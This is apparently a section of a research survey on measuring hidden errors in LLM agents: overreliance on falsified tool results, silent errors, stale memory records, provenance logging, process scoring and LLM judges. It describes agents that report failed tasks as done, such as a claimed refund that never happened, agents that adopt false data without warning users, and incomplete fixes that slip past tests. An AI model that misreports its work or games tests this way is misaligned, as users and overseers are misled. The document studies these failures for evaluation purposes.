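An evaluator can measure how much agents rely on a source by making it return wrong results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 models and three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that reads documents for the first) and a code executor.

The agents answered 418 factual questions using the web search, and a language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. The most plausible false answers had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the correct one, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current chancellor. The sub-agent returned five-sentence summaries in which the researchers had replaced one main claim. The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems using the code executor, and a program multiplied or divided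 every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half the problems, the program also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent used the false content in its final answer, out of those in which the content appeared in a tool's reply. These are the rates for plausible errors in seven of the models:

| Model | Web search (%) | Sub-agent (%) | Code executor (%) |
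|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7 | 49.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 57.7 | 35.5 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4 | 49.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0 | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4 | 40.5 | 60.4 |
| Mean of all 14 | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that an agent relies too heavily on its tools, because people give agents tools to supply information the model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured adoption on only the items that the model answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. Even on these items, the agents adopted the false content 56.4% of the time with the web search, 26.8% with the sub-agent and 33.5% with the code executor. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth,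 but several answered Albert II after reading the altered results. In a smaller test of the web search, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false answers overall, and 33% to 40% on items they had answered correctly without the tool.

Agents often mentioned a conflict in their reasoning without warning the user. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of the available reasoning summaries for web searches that misled it, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across all the models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content from the web search or the code executor included a warning. Nearly every model also called the code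 executor more often when its output was wrong, but the extra calls gave no clean result because the program altered the output of every successful execution.

The agents also trusted the code executor more than they trusted users. Six of the models adopted the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool and 1.8% of the time when it came from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways, such as whether the agent had a tool to call, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap. Whether search results came from a tool or the user made little difference.

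Labels on the search results had only a modest effect. Without labels, the six models adopted 75.4% of the plausible false answers. When the researchers labelled the results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told the models to take this into account, the rate fell to between 71.1% and 72.4%. About half or more of that drop came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The agents hardly distinguished between the sources, adopting 72.2% of the false answers labelled as coming from Reuters and 72.0% of those labelled as coming from Reddit. The rate was 70.3% with an explicit "Low" reliability label and 74.9% with a "High" one.

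These experiments count wrong answers, which an endpoint check would also catch. They are relevant to masked errors because the same six models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly when given correct search results, and an evaluator whose tools never fail would see only this figure. Relying on a correct search result isn't a provenance error, so the 94.2% doesn't hide a known number of mistakes. But it is weak evidence that the agents would notice if the search results were wrong.

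A bad source can also have little effect on the final score if a good one follows. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) scored answers to multi-step questions by their word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, an old and small model, scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when the results were misleading throughout. When only the early results were misleading, it scored 39.1.

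### Silent errors and overt ones

When a tool fails openly, the agent at least has a reason to look elsewhere. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using nine workflows from an e-commerce business, such as recommending products or summarising a live-stream. They recorded each workflow, cut the record off just after an important value and gave it to an agent to finish. The agent saw the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure such as an error message. It could then call any of the workflow's tools, and calling the original tool again returned the correct value.

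The researchers prepared 167 such stopping points and ran ten models on all three versions of each. Models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks after a correct value, 51% to 56% after an overt failure and 28% to 40% after a silent error. They detected and acted on a silent error in only 21% to 34% of runs. In one run, the user wanted advice based on an interest in stock-market news, but the record listed an article he had read under "Pet/Cat" instead of "Finance/Stocks". GLM-5.2 accepted this category, treated the absence of finance videos elsewhere in his history as further evidence for it, and recommended keywords such as cat litter.

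RITE includes two judgments that together could measure masking. When the agent calls the original tool again, a language model compares the result to the correct and wrong values. It separately judges whether the final answer completes the user's task. A full cross-table of the two judgments would show how many correct answers came from runs in which the agent never recovered the correct evidence. Zhang and colleagues report only parts of this table.

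Agents called the original tool again in 147 runs with a silent error. They got the correct value in 87 of these, and in the other 60 a value that matched neither the correct one nor the erroneous one. When agents noticed the problem, they completed 65.5% of the tasks if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they didn't. But retrieving the correct value didn't guarantee success. In one failed run, Qwen3.6-35B received a time window that was 140 seconds late. It then retrieved the correct window and used it to fetch viewers' comments, but made up a ten-minute "warm-up" period and chose the wrong comment as the last one.

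The opposite case, a right answer without recovered evidence, seems to be common. Averaged over the models, about a third of the 1,555 judged runs with a silent error succeeded, or roughly 510. Even if all 147 runs in which the agent went back to the source succeeded, about 70% of the successes would still have come from runs in which it didn't.

Some of these successes were surely legitimate. The correct value was sometimes available elsewhere, as in Qwen's case, where the user's task contained the right times. Some wrong values also made no difference to the result, as when average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both clear a 60-second threshold. A language model judged that the error was harmless in this way at 21 of the 167 stopping points. Leaving these out hardly changed the models' relative success after a silent error, so they can't explain most of the right answers. Still, because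 some successes were legitimate, the 70% is not a masked share. Calculating that share would require the missing cross-table and a check of each agent's other sources.

Telling agents to consider whether each tool result needed checking before they used it changed their behaviour more than their task success. Three models reran about half the stopping points with this instruction. GLM-5.2 called the original tool more than three times as often, but its task success rose only modestly. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks.

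### Values with an expiry date

RITE leaves outdated values untested, because its agents would have no evidence that a value had expired. Some tools do supply that evidence. A storage service may return a download link that works for 15 minutes, and only if the agent passes it on without changing a character. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, call such an item an observation contract:

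*C* = (*o*, *t*₀, *τ*, *π*),

where *o* is the item, *t*₀ the time of issue, *τ* its lifetime and *π* a test of whether a copy is intact. If the agent submits the copy *o′* at time *t′*, it keeps the contract only if

*t*₀ ≤ *t′* < *t*₀ + *τ* and *π*(*o′*) = 1.

Suppose the service issues a link at 10:00. An agent that uses an exact copy at 10:20 breaks the time condition. If it instead uses the link at 10:05 but has reordered part of the address, it breaks the other condition. Asking for a new link fixes the first mistake, but the agent can still reorder part of the new address.

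The benchmark has 33 tasks with a simulated clock, and 24 of them test both conditions. Wang and colleagues ran 38 models three times on each task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in 74.8%. The test did not include the newest Claude and GPT models. Some failures had little to do with provenance, such as leaving out a required field, and in some tasks the surrounding software was designed to alter links passing to or from the model.

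These errors show up in the final result because the server rejects expired or altered items. The furniture shop could do something similar by making its refund tool require the number of the policy version used for each refund. An agent working from the March note would submit version 7, and the tool could refuse the payment, so an error that would have gone unnoticed would make the task fail. However, an intact, unexpired link to another customer's invoice would still pass both of the server's checks.

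### Records that outlive their reasons

Most of what an agent remembers has no expiry date, and a change elsewhere can make it wrong. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes software. The agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library depends on a model, which depends on a signing key. Many conversations later, the user mentions a security notice that the key is no longer valid, but the notice doesn't name the library. When the user asks the agent to publish the library, the agent finds its old record, which was true when written, and publishes a library that no longer passes the check.

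The rule is that an item passes only if it is sound itself and everything it depends on passes. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no,

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) × pass(*u*₁) × … × pass(*u*ₙ),

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the exact versions that *v* depends on directly. One zero anywhere in the chain makes the product zero.

The researchers' memory system, Tether, adds a list of these versions to each verdict when the agent records it, since the information is usually in view then. Before the agent next reads its memory, an ordinary program follows the lists through the entire store. If anything in a verdict's chain has failed, has no settled verdict or has a newer recorded version, the program shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

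In 60 simulated histories, an agent with a similar memory but no such lists did well before anything failed, making 0.28 checks per item instead of one and publishing nothing it shouldn't have. After the failures, it published 844 of the 1,364 items whose fault lay further up the chain (62%). With Tether, the agent published four of them (0.3%) and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every earlier verdict after any failure was equally safe for these items but took 32% more checks than Tether.

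Tether's protection depends on how complete its lists are. In a test where the dependencies came up in a separate conversation from the verdict, the agent published 9.4% of the affected items if the dependencies came first and 22.1% if they came later. Among all the affected items in that test, it published one of 370 when the recorded chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Tether also depends on failures being recorded. When Qwen3.5-35B wrote the memory, it missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent verify everything if its lists are incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

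### What a provenance measure has to record

An evaluator needs more than a list of tool calls to grade provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the subject and describes a run as a network of items and steps connected by nine kinds of link. Some links record what happened, such as a step using a document or a new value replacing an old one. Others record that one thing caused or shaped another. A third group records whether a source supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim. An old note can cause a refund without justifying it, and an evaluator who treats causal links and supporting links as the same will miss that error.

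For the refund, a usable record would contain at least the following:

| What to record | In the example | What it lets an evaluator ask |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent's own note, copied from the policy | Can this source settle the refund limit? |
| Time | Copied in March, used in June | Could the limit have changed in between? |
| Version | Version 7, although version 8 is current | Has something replaced the source? |
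| Dependents | The payment and the reply to the customer | What needs correcting if the source was wrong? |

Software can log much of this automatically, but not all of it. If both the note and the new policy were in the agent's context, the log shows only that the agent could have used either. The evaluator has to change one of them and rerun the step to find out which one mattered. Logging also can't determine whether a source supports a claim, which takes judgment. The agent's statement that it followed the policy is the weakest evidence, because an agent can cite a document it didn't use. The survey also finds little sign that existing systems protect their logs against later changes, which matters if the company that runs the agent also keeps the log.

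None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final action, though the catalogue is a selection and other benchmarks may. The studies in this section do not test the whole chain either. Yang and colleagues count false values that reach the answer, ContractBench counts items that a server rejects, and the Tether experiments count faulty items that an agent publishes. BABA-Bench comes closer by counting actions taken without evidence in runs that reach every outcome, but most of those agents acted too early rather than on an old or unauthorised source.

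A direct test would invalidate the source without changing the value. For example, the shop could issue version 8 of its policy with the limit still at $200. An agent that reads the new version and an agent that relies on its March note will then pay the same refund and leave the database in the same state. If the evaluator has recorded which source each agent relied on, the masked share for this error is the proportion of passing runs that relied on the note.

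## Whether process measures can be trusted

A process measure can be wrong too. To check whether order A had the wrong address at turn 2, an evaluator has to rely on a reference route, a language model's judgment or the agent's own answer to a question. Any of these can indicate an error that never happened or miss one that did.

### Good runs that look bad

A measure that compares a coding agent's run with earlier solutions may give a good run a poor score if the agent fixes the bug in a way nobody has tried before. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In these tasks, an agent must resolve a real problem in a software project, and it passes if its changes satisfy the project's tests. The agents passed in 1,136 of the runs.

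AgentLens labels each step as exploration (such as reading code), implementation (editing it), verification (testing it) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges five passing runs of the same task into a graph, which branches wherever the runs differ. A run never forms part of its own reference. The quality score is

*q* = 0.25 *Cov* + 0.25 *Coh* + 0.18 *SC* + 0.12 *WS* + 0.10 *St* + 0.10 *O*,

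where every term runs from 0 to 100:

- *Cov* (coverage) is the share of steps on the closest reference path that the agent also took.
- *Coh* (coherence) rewards progress from exploring to editing to testing, and penalises going back or blindly retrying.
- *SC* is the share of the reference's stages that the agent matched at least once.
- *WS* measures how closely the order of the stages follows the reference.
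- *St* measures how well the individual steps match, taking their order into account.
- *O* is 100 if the run passed the tests and 0 if it failed.

AgentLens scores coherence by dividing the number of forward moves by the total number of forward and backward moves, then multiplying the result by the share of transitions that are not blind retries. An agent with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries in 12 transitions scores 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5, or 50 points out of 100.

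A passing run that scores below 47 is a "Lucky Pass". There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of the passing runs. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. A program sorted them into five groups:

| Kind of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests let through | 41 |
| Very short run with no testing | 19 |
| Different but valid solution | 15 |
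| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

AgentLens reports that 15 of the 122 (12.3%) were valid solutions that differed from the reference. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex found the right file, reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored only 37 because it had taken few of the reference steps. Excluding all 15 lowers the overall rate to 9.4% and the range to 0–21.4%.

Nobody checked by hand that these 15 solutions were valid or that the other 107 weren't. The program put a run in this group if it fitted none of the others, so 15 is not a reliable count of the good runs that AgentLens misjudged. Up to 65 of the 100 points also depend on resemblance to earlier runs, through coverage, the two stage measures and step matching. The coherence term can also be unfair, because an agent loses points for returning to the code after a failed test, although that is how people debug.

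The reference runs only have to pass the tests, so a Lucky Pass can help set the standard for other runs. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references from other passing runs, leaving out those by the model they were scoring, the Lucky rate fell to 8.3%. The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary because it comes from a different score, which they had tuned to separate passing runs from failing ones.

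Some of the results don't fit the description of Lucky Passes as chaotic. Regression loops, in which an agent goes back over earlier work, occurred in 48% of the highest-scoring passes and 18% of the Lucky ones, partly because those highest-scoring runs were longer. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but each took up an average of 11.4 steps in a Lucky run and 2.7 in a high-scoring run.

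One task produced 16 Lucky Passes. According to the published descriptions, the agent never edited the project's source code in two of them. If that is right, the tests for this task can pass without a fix, and the benchmark is as much at fault as the agent. Alternatively, AgentLens may have missed an edit.

These problems are a good reason not to grade an agent by its resemblance to other agents, but a much weaker objection to grading its state. After the furniture shop's customer gives an address for order B, the correct value is Oak Road whether the agent makes one lookup or five. An evaluator has to allow for what the agent has had a chance to learn, since an agent that hasn't yet needed the desk's delivery date has made no error by not knowing it. With that allowance, an agent that takes an unusual route gets the same score as one that takes a conventional route if both have the right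 slot values at every turn.

AgentLens doesn't check any slots, so its 10.7% figure is not the share of successful runs that hide state-tracking errors. An agent may have every fact right in a Lucky Pass, and a run that looks orderly may still include a wrong belief that the tests never expose.

### Judges that believe the agent

Many process measures have a language model read the transcript. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested such judges on false success, where the agent reports a failed task as done (the reverse of corrupt success). For example, an airline agent tells a customer it has refunded $686 to her card when the database contains no refund.

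Advani collected 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. A program classified the failures by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 false successes (36%). Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked.

Five judge models then read a sample of runs and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as less likely to be complete than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64, and it did no better when it also received the full task specification.

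Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a 0-to-1 scale, than runs in which the agent admitted failure or handed over to a person. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, so the message hurt that judge's performance overall. The other judges changed less consistently, and all of them stayed well below a useful level, so the closing language can explain only part of the problem.

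Advani compared the judges with simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words or, in AppWorld, the names of the agent's calls. He trained the classifiers on labelled runs and tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Benchmark | Best judge (AUROC) | Simple classifier (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The τ²-bench result is fairly strong evidence that these judges missed a pattern that was present in the text. The AppWorld comparison is less fair. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no because every run in that test had failed, whereas the classifier had to separate the failures that agents reported as successes from those they admitted.

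Advani also reports that, if each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes.

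The classifier also has serious limits. Half of its flags at that rate were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. It relies on words that tend to accompany a false success and doesn't check whether the refund exists. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

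A judge's flag is better evidence of an error than a clean verdict is of its absence. The judge's flags in Procedure-Aware Evaluation mostly held up on review, but Advani's results concern the failures that a judge misses. Process grading can give a judge narrower questions, such as whether the price in the agent's message matches the price in the tool's reply. However, a checklist of five concrete criteria didn't help, and the best judge still scored only 0.58. When a program can compare two values directly, the evaluator has no reason to ask a judge.

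### Asking the agent

An evaluator can also ask the agent what it believes is true, but the question may lead the agent to correct a mistake, which changes the rest of the run.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, avoid this with branch-based probing. After each turn, they copy the conversation so far and ask their question in the copy. The original continues without the question or the answer, so the agent can't learn from either. The separation isn't quite complete in their experiments, because they tell the agent in its opening instructions that such a question may come.

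The researchers used the method in a guessing game. One model secretly chooses one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and a second model tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In each copy, the researchers asked for the secret item's position on the list. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the game with named things, although a judge model found no contradictions in what GPT-4o told the guesser. This can happen if the secret item changes from a polar bear to a panda while all the replies so far fit both animals.

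GPT-4o may have generated a new number for each probe rather than repeatedly changing an earlier choice. It had never written a number down, and because the probes took place in copies of the run, it never saw its earlier answers to them. Branching prevents a probe from affecting the original run, but it can't prevent the model from inventing an answer. An evaluator can check a delivery address against the conversation but has nothing to compare with something like the agent's stated reason for choosing an order, so invented answers are a bigger problem there.

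Training an agent to answer probes consistently may improve the measurement without improving the agent's behaviour. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to give the same answer to the probe throughout a game. The rate at which it changed its answer fell from 37% to 14%, but it still contradicted itself in every test conversation.

To find out whether a probe reveals anything that the agent will act on, an evaluator can compare its answer with what the agent does next. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, did this with agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These agents sometimes see a knife on a table and then go looking for a knife. The researchers added a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", to the history *h* and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. Since some questions attract a "yes" regardless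 of the facts, they subtracted the preference that the model showed with no history:

*β* = [*ℓ*(yes | *h*) − *ℓ*(no | *h*)] − [*ℓ*(yes | no history) − *ℓ*(no | no history)],

where *ℓ* is the model's raw score for an answer. Suppose the model favours "yes" by 2.0 points with no history and by 1.5 with the history. *β* is −0.5, so what has happened in the task has moved it towards "no".

In 100 sampled cases, Wang and colleagues compared the probe's answer with the agent's next written thought about the same object. The two matched 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". This is good evidence that the probe wasn't simply producing invented answers, but it covers only objects the agent was about to think about. Dokme and Heck found that naming a slot can itself make its value easier to retrieve, so a probe may overstate how well an agent tracks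 the slots it isn't currently using.

A probed belief can also be false even when it matches the agent's next thought. The researchers selected 100 other cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation. On average, the probed belief was still wrong after the agent had received the correct information. When they added a description of the true state to the history, the belief became correct and the agents completed more of the tasks. The probe was useful because it could reveal a wrong belief that the agent went on to use.

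### Agreement on a wrong state

Some systems divide the work between a planner, which sets the next goal, and an actor, which carries it out. An evaluator can ask both for the current state and compare their answers without needing to know the true state. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two kinds of grid puzzle. In one of them, Sokoban, the agents must push boxes onto targets without trapping them against a wall.

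At each handover, the planner and the actor see the same picture and fill in the same form, and neither sees the other's entries. A program records a mismatch if

*v*(planner, *f*) ≠ *v*(actor, *f*) for at least one field *f*,

where *v* is the value that each has entered. Mismatches were common even when one model played both roles, with a rate of 27% for Claude Opus 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers replaced the pictures with text, the rates fell to 10% and 3%, so much of the disagreement came from misreading the image. At least one mismatch occurred in 85% of the failed runs they analysed.

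A mismatch proves that at least one of the two forms is wrong, but the program cannot detect an error that both share, such as placing the box one column too far to the right. Li and colleagues therefore measure correctness separately by comparing each form with the real state of the puzzle.

A match is weaker evidence that a value is correct if the two roles tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a field has two possible values and each role gets it wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time, including the 4% of the time when both are wrong, so about 6% of matches are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and 20% of matches are wrong. Using one model in both roles is likely to be closer to the second case than using two unrelated models.

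Agreement can still help improve an agent. When the program showed GPT-5.6 Sol and its actor, GPT-5.6 Terra, where their forms conflicted and let them discuss it, their success rate on the MiniGrid puzzle rose from 39% to 54%. They received no outside facts, so the discussion must often have led them to a better reading of the picture. When the researchers gave the same pair the true state in a different experiment, mismatches fell from 62% to 7% and success rose from 47% to 84%. But the true state made the two roles more accurate as well as more consistent, so the higher success rate can't be attributed to agreement alone.

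An evaluator can use disagreement to find errors cheaply, but needs a reference state to say that there were none.

### Deciding which step was to blame

When a measure finds something wrong, people want to know which step caused the failure. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often confuse this with two easier questions: what the agent will do next (the action level) and how uncertain the outcome is (the task level). Finding the cause means asking, at the step level, whether a particular action changed the outcome.

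One study covered 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a reported software problem. The next action was often predictable, mainly from the file paths that had just appeared in the agent's tool results. Uncertainty depended mostly on the task rather than on individual steps. Neither finding identifies the step that made a run succeed or fail.

The effect of a step is

*θ* = E[*Y*(*a′*) − *Y*(*a*) | *τ*],

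where *τ* is everything that happened before the step, *a* is the action the agent took, *a′* is an alternative, and *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. To estimate *θ*, the evaluator rebuilds the run up to that step, continues it many times with each action and compares the success rates. If the agent always chooses the same action there, the evaluator has to force the alternative.

This takes a lot of computing because most steps probably have only a small effect on success. If a different action would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the evaluator needs about 1,560 continuations with each action to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Testing one alternative at each step of a 30-step run would take about 94,000 continuations. He and colleagues found the effects in their own runs too weak to locate with a practical amount of computing.

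Having a judge read the whole transcript can give misleading results, even if it seems easier, because later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged. Suppose an agent picks the wrong order at step 3, opens its record at step 4 and changes the address at step 5. A judge who takes steps 4 and 5 as given may conclude that step 3 made no difference, because the address would still have changed at step 5. Yet if the agent had picked the right order, its later steps would have been different. He et al. varied how much of the run the judges could see, and found that the judges shifted their blame systematically when later steps were visible. He et al. conclude that such judges often measure how relevant a step looks rather than what it caused.

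This is a strong objection to claims about which step caused a failure, but an evaluator can measure state tracking without making such claims. The evaluator can establish that the agent had the wrong address at turn 2 by comparing it with the correct one, whatever happened at turn 4. When an error is masked, the run succeeds and there is no failure to explain, but the evaluator can still say when the wrong value first appeared and when it went away.

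### Predicting failures elsewhere

Even if a process measure is accurate, the shop's owner may learn nothing from it that the success rate doesn't already show. The main practical argument for counting masked errors is that they will cause failures with other customers, and someone has to test that prediction.

AgentLens provides only indirect evidence. A second score, which used similar components but left out the test result, separated passing runs from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.77. But it scored runs that had already finished, and Sahoo and colleagues had chosen its weights to separate passes from failures well on a smaller set of runs. A link between untidy work and failure in the same run doesn't show that a Lucky Pass predicts failure in a later run.

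The success rate and the Lucky rate seem to contain different information. Ranking the eight models by each gives a correlation of only about 0.26, where 1 would mean that the models with the most passes always had the fewest Lucky ones. GPT-4o passed 35% of its runs, the lowest rate, but only 4% of its passes were Lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77%, and 19% of its passes were Lucky. With only eight models, the correlation is very uncertain. It also doesn't show which of the two rates to trust, because a noisy measure could also differ from the success rate.

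He and colleagues tried to forecast success before the agent took its first step, using an estimate from replayed runs. On software projects not used for fitting, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. This shows that a quantity computed from an agent's process can be clearly defined and still fail to predict success, though the result doesn't rule out useful warnings later in a run.

A better test would use one set of tasks to score the process and another to look for failures. Suppose two agents each pass 80 of 100 runs in which the customer ends by asking for both orders to go to Elm Street. The first has masked errors in 20 of its passes and the second in 4. The evaluator then repeats the runs with the customer stopping one message earlier. If half of the masked errors now affect the result, the first agent will pass about 70 runs and the second about 78. If the two agents still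 do equally well, the process score was not useful for predicting the effect of this change.

The comparison has to be between agents with similar success rates, since weaker agents will usually do worse on both sets. It also has to allow for task difficulty and length, because hard, long tasks give an agent more chances to lose track and to fail. Sahoo and colleagues suggest a related test as future work. They would train one copy of a model on high-scoring passing runs and another on the same number of randomly chosen passing runs, then see which copy does better on new tasks.

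### What a sound state measure needs

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by meeting a few conditions:

- Work out the reference state from the conversation and tool results up to each turn, without looking at how the run ended. Mark a slot as unknown if the agent has had no chance to learn its value.
- Accept any route on which the slots are right.
- Ask probe questions in a copy of the run, and compare the answers with the agent's next actions in the original.
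- Include some questions that have no answer yet, to see how often the agent makes one up.
- Compare each value with the reference state, and not only with the agent's other statements or with another agent's.
- Report when an error was present. Say that it caused a failure only after replaying the run without it.

The measure also needs known error rates. To find out how many errors it misses, the evaluator can plant errors in some runs and count how many the measure detects. If it detects a share *s* of runs with an error and wrongly flags a share *w* of those without one, then

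true share = (flagged share − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

Suppose a measure detects 80% of the runs with an error and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 8 of 100 passing runs, the estimated share with a masked error is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, or four runs. About five of the eight flags would be false, and the measure would have missed about one of the four runs with errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since a measure that catches an impossible address may still miss a plausible address attached to the wrong order.
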